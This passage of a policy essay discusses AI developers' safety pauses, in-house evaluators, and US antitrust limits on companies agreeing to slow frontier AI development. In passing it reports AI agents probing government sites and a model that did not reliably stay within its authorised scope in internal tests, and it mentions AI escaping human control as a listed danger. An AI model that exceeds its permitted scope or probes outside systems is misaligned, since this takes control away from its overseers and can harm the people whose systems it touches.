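Developers have also stopped work when a rival could have used the time to overtake them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error (Holland & Knight). In September it paused training of its latest models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

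So companies can pause even when they have competitors. But these pauses followed incidents, and the companies might have stopped sooner or for longer if they'd had no rivals. They also had reasons to pause other than caution, such as the threat of lawsuits and regulation. Both companies were dealing with their own safety problems that summer, so we can't tell from the timing whether one company's restraint made the other's easier, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict.

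On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies may accept such measures more readily when their rivals do too. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it's little evidence of what a company would do if keeping its promise meant falling behind.

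### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development begins with independent evaluators who would work inside each developer with access much like an employee's. They would check safety practices, report incidents as they happened and assess new models. Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic has committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and acting alone raises no antitrust problem.

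The difficulty is who chooses and pays the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also objects that METR, a non-profit evaluator, receives funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The Accenture contract resembles the old system in Gujarat, where plants hired their own auditors, though neither arrangement proves that an evaluator is biased.

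If the report is right, the contract is worth $200 million a year. Suppose a critical assessment would raise the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points. Being strict would then cost the evaluator an expected $20 million for each year of the contract at stake. If there were a 2 percent chance that anyone would detect a falsely reassuring assessment, the evaluator would need to lose at least

$20 million / 2% = $1 billion

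on detection for honesty to pay. A government or common fund could avoid this problem by assigning evaluators, paying them and having independent teams repeat some of their tests, as in the Gujarat experiment.

### Fewer developers or more

Supporters of consolidation can point to the evidence on races and on limited liability. A merger of two leading developers would remove one source of catastrophic mistakes and give the remaining company more assets to back its promises. If the merged company were then well ahead of its rivals, it would also have more time for testing. In Gan's model, two racing labs are less likely to cause a catastrophe than three.

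But the merged company would have to be well ahead of everyone. A merger wouldn't slow the remaining frontier rival or the open-weight developers, and it might create a stronger challenger to whoever was leading. More customers would also depend on the same model, so one company's mistakes would affect more people. Korinek and Vipra add that control over very capable AI could give a dominant company unprecedented power, a danger that accident statistics don't measure.

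Supporters of competition can point out that customers can switch from an unreliable assistant to another. If there are several developers, a government can also compare their incident records and suspend one model while users still have alternatives. Rivals can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

These benefits mostly concern everyday failures and outside scrutiny. They don't give a developer a commercial reason to spend months reducing a risk that customers can't see and that would mainly harm other people. So it matters whether rivals can cooperate on such risks while still competing for customers. US nuclear operators have cooperated by inspecting one another's plants. But they lose little by helping each other, whereas an AI developer that helps a rival may lose its lead.

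### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The antitrust risk of sharing technical safety information is usually relatively low. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as examples. An agreement to slow down development is much riskier. Amodei suggests that companies could agree on checkpoints, which would require safety tests before further development of a model with a certain dangerous ability, or could limit the computing power used for training. Holland & Knight warn that a court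 could see such a deal as an illegal agreement to restrict output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal.

Officials and developers disagree about how much antitrust law prevents. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. But Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Both could be right, because cautious company lawyers may forbid things that courts would allow. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released. Commercial rivalry could also explain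 it.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | The department's view of a specific plan | Often takes months |
| General guidance from the agencies | A statement of what they are unlikely to challenge | Doesn't stop private or state lawsuits |
| Existing law on joint research | Rule of reason, and actual rather than triple damages | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
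| New exemption | Protection from antitrust claims | Needs an act of Congress |

Private lawsuits are a real risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his proposal, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow development. The complaint relies on Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Endorsing an idea in public isn't necessarily an agreement, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their claim.

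### The proposed exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and assistance about listed dangers, such as AI that helps make weapons or escapes human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose.

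Just Security, whose contributors on this subject gave input on the bill, argues that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof is a serious safeguard, and the department could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall. But the protection for delays has weaknesses. Companies would have to notify the department but wouldn't need its approval, the notices would be secret, and the bill sets no time limit on an agreement. A newcomer harmed by a delay might not learn of it in time to object. By contrast, Felstead's proposal to change the law on joint research would allow safety-related limits on output only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

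Most of the unnamed antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries had often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another thought agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all, because they lack the expertise and doing so could lead them to accept many other social and economic aims as reasons to restrict competition. The group is too small and informal to represent the profession.

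### Who would gain from a slowdown

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The American Conservative similarly objects that only established companies can afford to comply with demanding rules. If outside audits cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent at one with sales of $100 million.

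The objection is stronger against some measures than others. An agreement among the leaders to slow down would weaken their position by giving followers more time to catch up, unless it restricted the followers too. Audits, licences and shared standards are more likely to protect incumbents, particularly if the incumbents write them. Applying the most expensive requirements only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, because a newcomer could build a business before having to meet them.

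The Manhattan Institute proposes that developers that use an antitrust exemption should, in return, have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give smaller companies models to build on. It would also put more models beyond their developers' control, so the proposal depends on evaluators recognising a dangerous model before its release, which even the developers find difficult.

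A government could instead set the pace itself, so rivals wouldn't have to negotiate it with one another. Amodei has called regulating all US frontier developers the most effective method of pacing, and one of the Chamber of Commerce's experts who firmly rejected an exemption also preferred regulation. A US rule wouldn't bind foreign developers, whose models Meserole estimates are only four to six months behind. How much time the rule could provide would depend partly on how much those developers rely on copying American models.
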